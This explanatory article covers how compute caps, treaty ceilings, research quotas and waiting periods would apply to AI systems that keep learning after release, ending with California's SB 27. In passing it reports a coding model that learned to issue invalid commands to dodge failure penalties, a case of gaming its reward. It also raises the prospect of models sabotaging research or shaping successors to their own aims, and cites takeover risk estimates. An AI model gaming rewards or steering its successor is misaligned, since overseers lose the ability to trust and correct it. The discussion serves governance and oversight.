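# Hardware and compute caps on AI systems that keep learning

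## How an AI system keeps learning, and what a compute cap limits

A compute cap is a limit that a government, treaty or chip maker sets on how much computation people may use to train or run artificial intelligence (AI). Regulators favour caps because training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and hard to hide. Most proposals are meant for a model that a company trains once, tests, and then releases unchanged. But some systems now keep learning after release, and a limit designed for one large training run may not constrain them much.

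A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants, consists of billions of numbers called weights, or parameters, which determine its output for any input. During training, a program gives the model text or tasks, measures the error in its output, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Inference means running the model to produce output, and it normally leaves the weights unchanged.

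The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes how developers usually train a model, freeze it, evaluate it, and then deploy it. Once frozen, the model can talk with millions of people without learning from any of them. The developer may use their feedback to train a new version, but that version is also frozen and evaluated before anyone uses it. Testers therefore examine the same model that customers use.

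Continual learning is learning that goes on after a system has entered use, so that its abilities or behaviour keep changing. The Oxford group reserves the term for changes to the weights. A wider sense that includes notes the system keeps is more useful for judging caps, because good notes can also let a system do things in its sixth month that it could not do in its first. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (Chan, 2025) lists several reasons developers want systems that keep learning, including personalisation, keeping up with a changing world, and not having to retrain from scratch.

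### Counting computation

The unit of computation is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation: one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers. A total of FLOP measures work done, and FLOP per second measures speed. The standard estimate for the work of training a language model is

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a fragment of one. Active parameters are the weights the model uses for each token, which in many current models are a small share of the total. The factor of 6 comes from two passes through the network. The forward pass produces an output and takes one multiplication and one addition per active weight for each token. The backward pass calculates how to adjust the weights and takes about four more operations per active weight. Inference needs only the forward pass, so it requires about 2 ×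 active parameters × tokens.

NVIDIA, for example, reports on research models with 3 billion parameters trained on 164 billion tokens, which comes to about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. The formula omits the computation that relates each token to all the earlier ones, so it underestimates the total for very long texts. It is still accurate enough to compare the ways a system can keep changing. Companies seldom publish the figures the formula needs, so several estimates below assume a hypothetical model with 30 billion active parameters.

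### Four routes by which a system goes on changing

**Repeated training on new experience.** The clearest example in a product comes from Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with its own AI model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor uses reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model by rewarding some outputs over others. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current model and turns the users' reactions into rewards. It then updates all the weights, runs tests to catch any serious decline, and releases the result. The cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison on live users, edits by a model trained this way stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

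Those are modest gains, but the loop also changes behaviour in ways Cursor did not plan. Cursor at first threw away examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands when it was likely to fail a task, which avoided the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting such commands as failures.

If the imaginary model trained on 5 billion tokens per cycle, each cycle would take about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. To finish within five hours, it would need at least 125 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Developers also do this kind of training in larger, less frequent steps. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor further trained Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, on a large body of code before starting reinforcement learning.

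**Edits that a model makes to its own weights.** Here the model writes the material it trains on. Google's "sleep framework" is the most developed recent example, and it builds on SEAL, an earlier experiment in which a model learned to write its own training examples. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) describes the framework, which is meant to solve catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose old abilities as it learns new ones. The framework replaces the split between training and use with alternating phases of wake and sleep.

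While awake, the model takes in new data and stores it in the parts of the network that change quickly. During sleep, it receives little or no outside input and goes through two stages. In the first, consolidation, the framework switches on a small set of fresh weights in a part of the network that changes slowly, and trains only those weights until the enlarged model reproduces what the model had learned before sleep. It can then clear space in the quick-changing part without losing the contents. In the second stage, "dreaming", the model writes synthetic training examples. A filter keeps the most promising ones and a few at random, and each is used to train a separate copy of the model. If the copy does better on a test, the example earns a reward, so the model gradually learns to write examples that improve its performance.

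Behrouz and colleagues tested this on facts from 200 text passages, asking 974 questions without giving the model the passages. The original model answered 31.9% correctly, and ordinary further training on the passages raised that only to 32.0%. SEAL reached 43.2% and the best sleep variant 46.2%. Without dreaming, that variant fell to 36.2%, so most of its improvement came from the self-written examples. Results in mathematics were less consistent. A model with 8 billion parameters rose from 73.8% to 79.2% on one year's problems from a competition for American school students, but only from 68.1% to 69.0% on the next year's. These experiments used small models and tasks whose answers are easy to score. The paper describes models that "recursively improve themselves", but its experiments are better evidence that a model can retain new knowledge than that it can improve indefinitely.

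The computation can be tiny. The test with 200 passages used five dreams per passage, or 1,000 in total. If each dream were 500 tokens long and the model had 8 billion parameters, one training pass over all of them would take about 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, or about a minute on one of the chips above. Learning to write good dreams takes many times more computation, because the method trains a new copy of the model for each candidate.

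**External memory.** A system can also change its behaviour without changing its weights, by writing notes, files or databases and reading them later. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a commercial version for agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps. The memories are files that several agents can share, and a log records which agent wrote what, so that a developer can restore an earlier version. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents 'dream'* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the company added a feature that lets agents review recent work, look for recurring mistakes and choose what to store. Anthropic calls this "dreaming", but it rewrites notes, whereas Google's method of the same name rewrites weights.

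Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) notes that a model has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next. An experiment with the video game Pokémon Red, recounted in 杨's *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (2026), suggests how much this choice matters. An older model, Sonnet 3.7, wrote 413 memory files in 10,000 steps, many of them soon useless, and won one of the game's badges. The newer Fable 5 kept 9 files and won four badges, and Opus 5.5 finished the game. The newer models are better at most things, so better notes can't be the only reason for their progress. A Korean summary of Anthropic's work, *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), gives a cleaner comparison. On 25 questions about company documents, the same model met 61% of the grading criteria with both search and a wiki built from the documents, and 53% with search alone. The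 wiki brought no clear gain on a task where finding a single document was usually enough.

Building and maintaining such a wiki also takes computation, but all of it is inference. Anthropic also tested its memory system on 350,000 internal documents, about 420 million tokens. The imaginary model could read them all once using about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly 1/35 of the compute used in one five-hour training cycle.

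People disagree about how much a system can learn from notes. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares learning this way to a line of beginners on the saxophone, each of whom tries once and leaves written advice for the next. He argues that no text would let the last one play well on the first attempt. That seems right for skills like playing an instrument, but it is less clear for office work or programming, where a written rule or a worked solution may be most of what a newcomer lacks.

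**Helping to build a successor.** A running system can stay unchanged while it writes code or runs experiments for the model that will replace it. If that model then does the same for the next, the result is recursive self-improvement. *Anthropic's filing puts self-building AI at the threshold* (Linford, 2026) reports from the company's amended stock-market prospectus that its model Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's new code. The prospectus also warns that AI's acceleration of research may imminently cross a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The 90% figure doesn't measure how much of the research Claude does, since people may still choose what to build and judge whether it worked.

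This route uses the most compute. According to Linford, Anthropic's internal use of Claude, valued at the prices customers pay, overtook its payroll in April 2026. Training the successor takes additional compute. For the imaginary model, training on 30 trillion tokens would take 5.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, as much compute as 6,000 of the five-hour cycles.

### What is in use in late 2026

External memory is now an ordinary commercial feature, and AI-written code is routine inside at least one leading laboratory. Some products also train on live use, but the well-documented cases are narrow. Cursor did this first with Tab, a model that suggests the next edit as a programmer types, and reported that rolling out a new version and collecting data on it took 1.5 to 2 hours. Models that edit their own weights still appear only in research papers. The same is true of the designs behind the sleep framework,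 which Google researchers presented in *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025), and of a related design that updates a model's core memory while it runs, described in *Titans + MIRAS* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni, 2025).

The large general-purpose models still follow the old cycle, according to their makers. Anthropic tells developers that it does not update the weights of a model it has released under a given name, and that any updated version gets a new name. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, which announced the framework on 27 October 2026, described language models as "largely static" once deployed.

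The interval between versions has shortened. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol on 22 September 2026 and GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, according to news coverage collected by Last Week in AI (2026). Work on the two may have overlapped for months, so the week between releases does not show how much training separates them. But for a customer who always uses the newest version, frozen models released at that pace start to resemble one model that keeps changing, and a safety test describes it only until the next release.

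### What each kind of cap limits

"Compute cap" can refer to at least four different limits. A cap on total operations limits how many FLOP any training run may use, and stricter versions also apply to running systems. A cap on operations per second makes the same work take longer but doesn't prevent it. A cap on connected chips limits how many can work together on one job, which matters because the largest training runs need thousands of chips constantly exchanging data. A research compute cap limits the share of a company's computation that may go into making AI more capable, leaving the rest for serving customers.

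| Cap on | Repeated training | Self-made edits | External memory | Building a successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total operations | Only if the cap adds up successive updates | Hardly, since single edits are small | Only if the cap counts inference | The successor's training run, but not the help with research |
| Operations per second | Slows it | Slows it | Slows it | Slows it |
| Connected chips | Large updates only | Hardly | Hardly | The successor's training run |
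| Share of a company's compute | If updates count as research | If the developer makes them, but not if a customer does | Not when it serves customers | Both the training run and the help with research |

Only the limit on speed affects all four routes, because it slows everything the chips do. A chip held to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second can still perform about 3 × 10²² FLOP in a year, ten times the total for NVIDIA's research models, so a speed limit delays learning without setting a point at which it must stop.

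The share cap has a different weakness, which Cursor's loop shows. When Composer answers a programmer, the computation serves a customer, and five hours later the same session is training data. An accountant could book the weight update as research, but the billions of tokens of ordinary use that made the update possible may well have used more compute, and a cap that exempts customer service would not limit that use.

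People disagree about how much of a system's improvement after release requires computation that an outsider can see and withhold. Those who want a fixed ceiling think the dangerous part takes enough compute to be detected. Advocates of rationing and waiting periods focus on the system's successor, which takes the most compute to build, and would settle for slowing it down. Others would put the limit into the chip itself, because they doubt that anyone can see the computation from outside. Those who would regulate changes and capabilities instead expect a compute cap to miss too much of the learning, because a minute of self-training or a folder of notes already takes little compute.

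## The case for a fixed ceiling on computing power

Every powerful general-purpose AI so far has come from enormous computations on neural networks. *AI scaling*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, reports that training with more compute, power and data has consistently led to better performance. If nobody knows another way to build such systems, a government can limit them by limiting the computation. For this reason, the physicist Anthony Aguirre calls for hard caps on the computation used to train and run AI in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). In the chapter *How to not build AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most things), he writes that these computations are so difficult and expensive that not doing them is, in a sense, easy.

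Chips are much easier to ration than software, which anyone can copy for almost nothing and send across a border. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the chip supply chain. NVIDIA designs the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three of its plants support the process used for most AI chips. One Dutch firm, ASML, builds the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate the specialised memory. China has an emerging supply chain of its own, according to the draft, but nobody could set up another one secretly.

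Large collections of chips are also hard to hide. A data centre with 100,000 chips is noticeable from its size and power use, and newspapers often report on it. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Detectability is therefore a strong argument for capping the biggest training runs, but a much weaker one for capping the small updates that keep a released system learning.

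MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that developers learn what a model can do only after training it, which may be too late. They can estimate its training compute before they start, and an outsider who monitors the chips can check the figure. MIRI would prefer to limit dangerous abilities directly if anyone could predict them. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their US bill of September 2026, takes that direct approach, defining superintelligence by what a system can do and giving no compute figure. MIRI admits that compute tracks ability only roughly and that nobody knows how much a dangerous system would need, and it takes this uncertainty as a reason to set the ceiling low.

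### MIRI's draft agreement

The draft aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which it defines as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states. The restrictions would last until the world could proceed safely, which might take decades.

The agreement would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. A run of that size cost about a million dollars in 2025. The limit is low enough to rule out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early that year, which took roughly four times as much compute. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code, data and expected computation in advance, and could use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. A technical body could halt it if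 the model began to show worrying abilities. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no permission. The technical body could also make exceptions for fields such as medicine and self-driving cars.

A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of an existing model. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the main ceiling and published the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues see no way to stop people from using those models, but think the coalition could stop anyone from changing them much.

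The rules on chips make these numbers enforceable. Within 120 days, each country would have to find every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, place it in a declared facility and register its location, type and quantity. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Owners could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. The figure of 16 is based on how long a cluster of that size would take to reach each limit. Sixteen H100s, running at half their theoretical speed in a low-precision number format, perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. They would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with an undeclared cluster could therefore break the reporting rule fairly easily, but breaking the ceiling would be slow. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably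 couldn't reliably find clusters this small.

The agreement would also prohibit or control some research, including work on training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, ways of spreading training across unmonitored sites, and the design of better AI chips. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea", but a limit on computation alone would still let AI improve through better methods.

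The draft defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, so it covers Cursor's reinforcement learning and a model's edits to its own weights. But the thresholds apply to each run, and the draft does not specify whether successive updates to a model count as one run, which a treaty could hardly leave open. One five-hour cycle of the imaginary model with 30 billion active parameters takes about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a tenth of the amount that requires approval. If each cycle counts as a new run, the developer can repeat it indefinitely without approval. But if all the cycles count as one run, the developer needs approval by the third day and breaks the 10²³ limit after about 23 days.

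The chip rules close part of the gap. The hypothetical cycle needs at least 125 chips to finish in five hours, so it would have to run in a declared facility, where inspectors would at least see it. On 16 undeclared chips, each cycle would take about 39 hours, which is slower but not prohibitive. The training limits don't cover external memory at all, because writing notes doesn't change any parameters. The draft also leaves prompting out of its list of development methods. However, Scher and colleagues want the technical body to watch for new prompting methods that make an old model perform much better, and the body could then revise the thresholds.

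Scher and colleagues acknowledge that new abilities or development methods could weaken the agreement. Inspectors can detect the training of a new AI much more easily than forbidden research done by an existing one. This seemed manageable in August 2025, because existing models did not seem clearly capable of contributing much to superintelligence just by running. That judgement is less certain now that Claude writes most of Anthropic's new code. The 2026 version of the paper adds that an innovation making much better use of inference or fine-tuning would be a major risk to the agreement, and might come with little warning. A breakthrough in continual learning would fit that description well.

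### Aguirre's two limits

Aguirre's ceiling is a thousand times higher, and he adds a limit on speed. No more than 10²⁷ FLOP could go into producing any AI output, and no system could run faster than 10²⁰ FLOP per second. When he wrote in March 2025, no existing model had used that much compute in training. The speed limit is about the peak speed of 100,000 H100s. Developers would have to report their computation starting at 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. Laws would set the limits, and chip features that meter computation or restrict connections would help enforce them.

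He expects these caps to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, but he thinks a ceiling would have to be quite low to stop AGI capable of serious disruption. He relies on strict legal liability and licensing for that. In a footnote, he also suggests it would be wise to forbid systems that can improve themselves autonomously, whatever their size.

His treatment of updates is clearer than MIRI's. The essay's *Appendixes* define the computation behind an output as every earlier computation that could have changed it. An accountant would find the total by working backwards from the output through the model's run, its training and the preparation of its data. If another AI produced some of that data, the accountant would include that AI's computation too, stopping only where a person had significantly changed the material. A fine-tuned model's total therefore includes the original model's whole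 total, plus the fine-tuning and the preparation of its data. The total for a small model trained on a larger one's answers includes the larger model's training as well.

Under this rule, a developer gains nothing by splitting its training into small pieces. A model that had reached the ceiling could not learn anything more through its weights. The definition also covers external memory, since the computation that wrote a note could have changed any later answer that drew on it. Aguirre is not quite consistent about this, because his main provision caps the computation behind each output, while his worked example applies the same number to training alone, which would exclude notes.

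For most learning systems the ceiling is too high to matter. Suppose the developer first trains the imaginary model with 5.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and then updates it every five hours. If each cycle adds 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP of training and 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP of inference to generate the sessions, the model will take a little over 470 years to reach the ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP. Aguirre counts the right thing, but a regulator who wanted to restrain this kind of learning would need a far lower ceiling.

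### Why a limit on speed reaches further

A limit on one training run presupposes a run with a beginning and an end. A system that updates its weights all day has no obvious end, and its developer can declare a new beginning whenever the total gets inconvenient. To apply a speed limit, a regulator needs only a clock:

computation in any period ≤ speed limit × length of the period

The limit therefore applies to all four ways a system keeps changing, though it covers research on a successor only if the regulator treats the copies doing the research as one system. A system running continuously at Aguirre's limit would take 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, to perform 10²⁷ FLOP.

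His definition of speed covers both learning and running. He divides the growth in total computation from one output to the next by the time between them. If the developer updates the weights between two answers, the update counts towards the speed of the second answer. A company therefore could not get around a cap on speed by keeping a system's replies slow while training it intensively in the background.

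The effect again depends on where the limit is set. The training in the imaginary five-hour cycle averages 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, one two-thousandth of the limit. A regulator could lower the limit enough to slow this training, but that would slow ordinary use too. *Keep the Future Human* estimates in a footnote that the original GPT-4 needed a few times 10¹⁵ FLOP per second to write at the pace of human thought. A limit of 5 × 10¹⁶ would therefore hold a similar model to between ten and twenty times human pace. That would be enough for one very busy assistant, but not for a service with millions of users unless the law counted each copy as a separate system. A developer could then stay under the limit by spreading the learning over many copies.

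Still, slowing a system down gives people more time to test each version before the next replaces it. MIRI's draft also limits speed, though less visibly. Outside declared facilities, nobody could assemble hardware with more combined speed than 16 H100s. Inside them, the technical body could restrict operations per second to help inspectors distinguish running a model from training one.

### A ceiling has to fall as methods improve

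Better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computation, so a ceiling that is safe this year may not be safe next year. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the required computation falls by a factor of three each year, and MIRI says newer data point to a faster decline. Even at the slower rate, the ceiling after *t* years would have to be

10²⁴ ÷ 3ᵗ FLOP

to hold ability where it was at the start. In a little over four years it would reach 10²² FLOP, the level below which the draft does not even ask for a report. The largest cluster that could safely go unmonitored would shrink at the same rate, from 16 chips to less than one within three years.

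This is a serious problem for the argument from detectability. The case for a ceiling rests on large computations being easy to find, but each reduction extends the ban to computations that are harder to find. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if the trend continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could monitor those or should want to.

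Their main reply is the research ban, since the ceiling can stay where it is if methods stop improving. Because no ban would be perfect, they start with a low ceiling as a buffer and have the technical body test models trained with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. If those models turned out more capable than expected, the body's director could immediately lower the thresholds for thirty days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree to keep the change. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests a rule for choosing the new number. Regulators would run a broad set of ability tests and lower the ceiling when a model reached a given score with less computation than the previous best.

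Caps may also slow the improvement of methods, since researchers need computation to test new ideas. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examines how many past innovations their inventors could have developed under a given cap. It concludes that caps may slow progress, but that even doubling or halving a cap would make relatively little difference to the number of innovations it blocked.

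How well the reply works depends on whether governments can enforce the research ban. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. Interviews and whistleblowers might therefore expose a large secret project, but they are less confident of catching a handful of researchers who use common hardware. Aguirre's main provisions do not include a general research ban. An international agency could lower his ceiling to compensate for better methods. He accepts, however, that the amount of computation might in time become largely irrelevant, and that governments would then have to regulate risks and abilities instead.

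Lowering the ceiling also doesn't affect models that already exist. MIRI's draft would let people keep using them, and only the limit on further training would restrict what they learn. That limit would have to fall too, because better fine-tuning methods would improve a model more with the same 10²³ FLOP.

### Lifting a ceiling could release a sudden jump

A ceiling stops developers from combining better methods with more chips, but both can keep accumulating while it is in force. Suppose a ban on large runs lasts three years, and each year methods become three times as efficient and the stock of chips doubles. Developers would then have methods 27 times as efficient and eight times as many chips, so the first run after the ban could have 216 times the effective computing power of one before it. Without the ban, people would have seen a series of intermediate systems and had some chance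 to learn from each. On this view, a temporary ceiling could leave people less prepared than no ceiling.

MIRI's draft would limit both research and the supply of chips. Its research ban covers training methods and chip design, and the coalition could cap annual chip production at enough to replace worn-out chips and allow modest growth. One stated purpose of the cap is to stop countries from stockpiling chips for use after they leave the coalition. A country that withdrew would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters. If it then pursued superintelligence, other members could act against it, using force as a last resort.

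Scher and colleagues would want to see years of successful research on making AI do what people intend, and agreement among experts that the methods work, before the ceiling is lifted. They might then want a single internationally monitored project to take the next steps, rather than have everyone start racing again at once. Aguirre's agency could also raise his ceiling gradually, for example when developers could prove that larger systems were safe. If governments keep control of how the ceiling is lifted, they can replace one large jump with several smaller ones.

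A sudden collapse of the agreement is harder to deal with than a planned end. The draft leaves existing chips in place so people can keep using AI, and it acknowledges that a country that broke the agreement might therefore move quickly. Destroying the chips and the factories might put a decade or more between a violation and a dangerous system, but the draft considers giving up useful AI too great a loss. Aguirre's proposal is more vulnerable to a collapse because its main provisions limit neither research in general nor chip production.

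Neither chip quotas nor a ban on new methods would stop systems that keep learning from adding to the backlog. While a ceiling was in place, companies could keep collecting users' sessions, corrections and agents' notes. When it was lifted, they would have years of this data to train on.

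## The case for rationing research compute and imposing waiting periods

Slowing training should leave a smaller backlog of unused methods and data than banning it, because developers can keep using new ones as they appear. Those who favour rationing want each improvement in AI to take longer, so that safety work and governments can keep up. They mainly want to limit AI that helps build its own successors, because they expect progress to speed up most there.

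In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mostly because AI now helps to build the next generation. He uses "pacing" to mean that companies keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe and have outside evaluators confirm it. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models were then too weak to teach much about the dangers. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are capable enough to be worth studying, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if it is spent on safety research.

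### Four ways to slow a developer down

The most detailed set of proposals is *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It describes four measures that the US government could impose on American companies, from the simplest to the most demanding.

The simplest option is a temporary pause. A company could not train a new leading model, and would have to spend all its computation on serving outside customers and leave idle whatever it couldn't sell. The group sees this as a stopgap and warns that companies might generate training data in advance and that their engineers could go on making models cheaper to run.

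The next measure sets quotas for how a company uses its computation. At least 70% would go to outside customers and at least 25% to safety research, leaving at most 5% for making AI more capable. Since regulators would struggle to tell safety research from other research, the company would have to publish the code and results from the 25%, with limited exceptions. A company that used this share to make its models more capable would then be funding work that benefits its competitors. But a company that has to publish its safety research may keep its best code out of the experiments, which would make them less relevant. The group would therefore start the safety quota at around 5% and adjust the publication rules before raising it.

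The quotas share the weakness that Cursor's loop exposes, since a company could serve customers with its 70% and then train on the records. The quotas alone would hardly affect such a loop, because a company with 100,000 chips could use 5,000 for research, enough for 40 loops of the size estimated earlier for the imaginary model. The AI Futures Project would close this gap by having companies agree not to train on customer data or anything else they retain from serving customers, and not to buy AI-generated data from outside. A company under the quotas could then no longer run the kind of loop that Cursor runs every five hours.

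Under a waiting period, or deployment lag, companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months. They could sell it to the public in the meantime, so outsiders would get to know each model before it began to speed up its maker's research. The wait would also postpone when a model could sabotage research or shape the next model to suit its own aims. Auditors would need to judge whether a model's work counted as AI research, which the group thinks is feasible after some trial and error.

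The last measure is a ceiling on risk, which the group considers the best option if governments can make it work. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's operations lead to an irreversible catastrophe, and the company would have to keep that chance below a set limit. As an example, the group supposes that moving at full speed from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything would take 18 months and carry a 75% chance of AI takeover. It guesses that a good regime could reduce that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Divided among three companies, this is roughly 1% per company per month. At exactly 1% each, the total risk would reach 40% in about 17 months, so a much longer transition would need a lower monthly limit.

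The group admits this is an enormous risk to permit. The US aviation regulator, by comparison, allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A risk ceiling also relies on the assessors' judgement. Companies would press them for favourable estimates, and a hostile government could use them to punish a company it disliked. Quotas on computation are cruder, but they apply to every company equally and make cheating easier to prove.

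### Why a compute share works early and a waiting period late

The AI Futures Project used its own forecasting model to compare the measures. It assumed that the quotas begin once AI has fully automated software engineering, and that the published safety research helps capabilities as much as another 5% of computation would. It found that fixed-share quotas provide most of their extra time while AI is still relatively weak, and that a waiting period allows faster progress than the quotas at first and slower progress later.

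Suppose four successive generations of AI would take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months to build at full speed, because each one speeds up work on the next. If rationing research compute halved the pace throughout, each generation would take twice as long, and 12 of the 22.5 added months would come before the first was finished.

A nine-month wait would do little at that stage, because people would still be doing most of the research and a nine-month-old model would help almost as much as a new one. The wait would matter a lot by the fourth generation, because building that generation in six weeks requires help from the third, which the researchers could not use for nine months. They could continue with older models, but more slowly.

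The group considers the later time more valuable because going too fast is more dangerous when AI is more powerful, and because better models can do more of the safety research. People who doubt that AI will soon improve itself rapidly should also find a waiting period easier to accept. If they are right, models will improve slowly enough that using an older one is only a small disadvantage.

Lifting a quota, like lifting a ceiling, could cause a sudden jump in the computation used for research. A company limited to using 5% of its computation for research could use up to twenty times as much on the day the rule ended. The group worries about this more for international agreements, which might last for decades, than for American rules that it expects to provide about a year of extra time.

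### What Anthropic has adopted and proposed

By the end of November 2026, Anthropic had adopted a very short waiting period. It pledged that for 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Anthropic calls this an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time.

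Amodei wants the law to require more than this. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the proposed legal wait is 60 to 90 days and that Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The delay may set progress back by less than six weeks, because researchers can improve their methods in the meantime and use them in the run.

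Amodei still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he explains that he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His outline for legislation combines a speed limit on self-improvement with risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators who work inside the companies.

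The AI Futures Project estimates that American companies lead Chinese ones by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the American companies stopped, since much of its progress comes from copying their models and methods. By this estimate, the United States could slow down on its own for about a year without falling behind China. The group also points out that American companies can't yet protect their models from foreign intelligence services, so a faster race might give China better models to steal.

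Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks Anthropic's 14 days are almost worthless. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and said Amodei was offering to slow to 50 when the driver ought to stop. After reading about the 14 days, Häggström changed the 50 to 85.

He supposes that six more generations of Claude might follow once self-improvement takes off. Waiting 14 days for each generation would total 84 days, waiting 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, and waiting nine months would total four and a half years. These are rough upper limits on the delay, because researchers can keep working with older models while they wait. Still, 14 days is very little time to study a new model before it helps build the next. The pledge is more useful as a test of whether a company can keep its newest model out of one kind of work. The legal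 version might cause enough delay to matter, but over six generations it could also use up the whole year that the United States is thought to have.

### California's SB 27

California may be the first place to write these ideas into law. On 7 December 2026 State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is sponsoring it along with two advocacy groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project. The bill combines a research compute cap with a waiting period. In August the AI Futures Project advised choosing one or the other. But in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026), published by the same group, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue that the two measures go well together, because the cap slows research at once and the waiting period slows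 it after AI has taken over the work. They have advised the Secure AI Project on the bill.

The limits apply to a "very large frontier developer". According to Lifland and colleagues, this means a company that has trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and has spent over $1 billion in the past 12 months on frontier research and development, including computation and pay. Becker said the bill would cover the five fastest-moving laboratories, but he did not name them.

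A research compute cap would let a covered company use no more than a set percentage of its computation for frontier research and development, including training, experiments and running AI agents that do research. An agent that writes notes for its own later research would use up part of this allowance, even though it changes no weights.

The waiting period starts from the last change to the weights of a "frontier model", one trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Until it ends, the company may train the model, evaluate it, serve it to customers and use it for safety and security. The company may not use the model to automate frontier research, or use the model's output to materially improve the design or training process of frontier AI.

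Companies would publish monthly reports on what their models can do, how they divide their computation, and how much employees think AI speeds up their work. The California Office of Emergency Services would adjust the cap and the waiting period every quarter, according to Focal News. The office could also limit the pace of progress in other ways or require companies to devote a minimum amount of computation to safety.

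| Provision | Figure in the bill | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Research compute cap | Percentage left blank | 1 April 2027 |
| Waiting period | Length left blank | 1 April 2027 |
| Emergency office's further powers | For the office to decide | July 2027 |
| Independent checks of the reports | None needed | 1 October 2028 |

The law's strength will depend largely on how those blanks are filled. A nine-month wait that covered existing models would, on its first day, bar companies from research with any frontier model whose weights had changed since the start of July 2026. A 14-day wait would affect only models changed in the second half of March 2027. The timetable is also very tight. White (2026), in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, writes that the legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January, less than three months before the limits are due to start.

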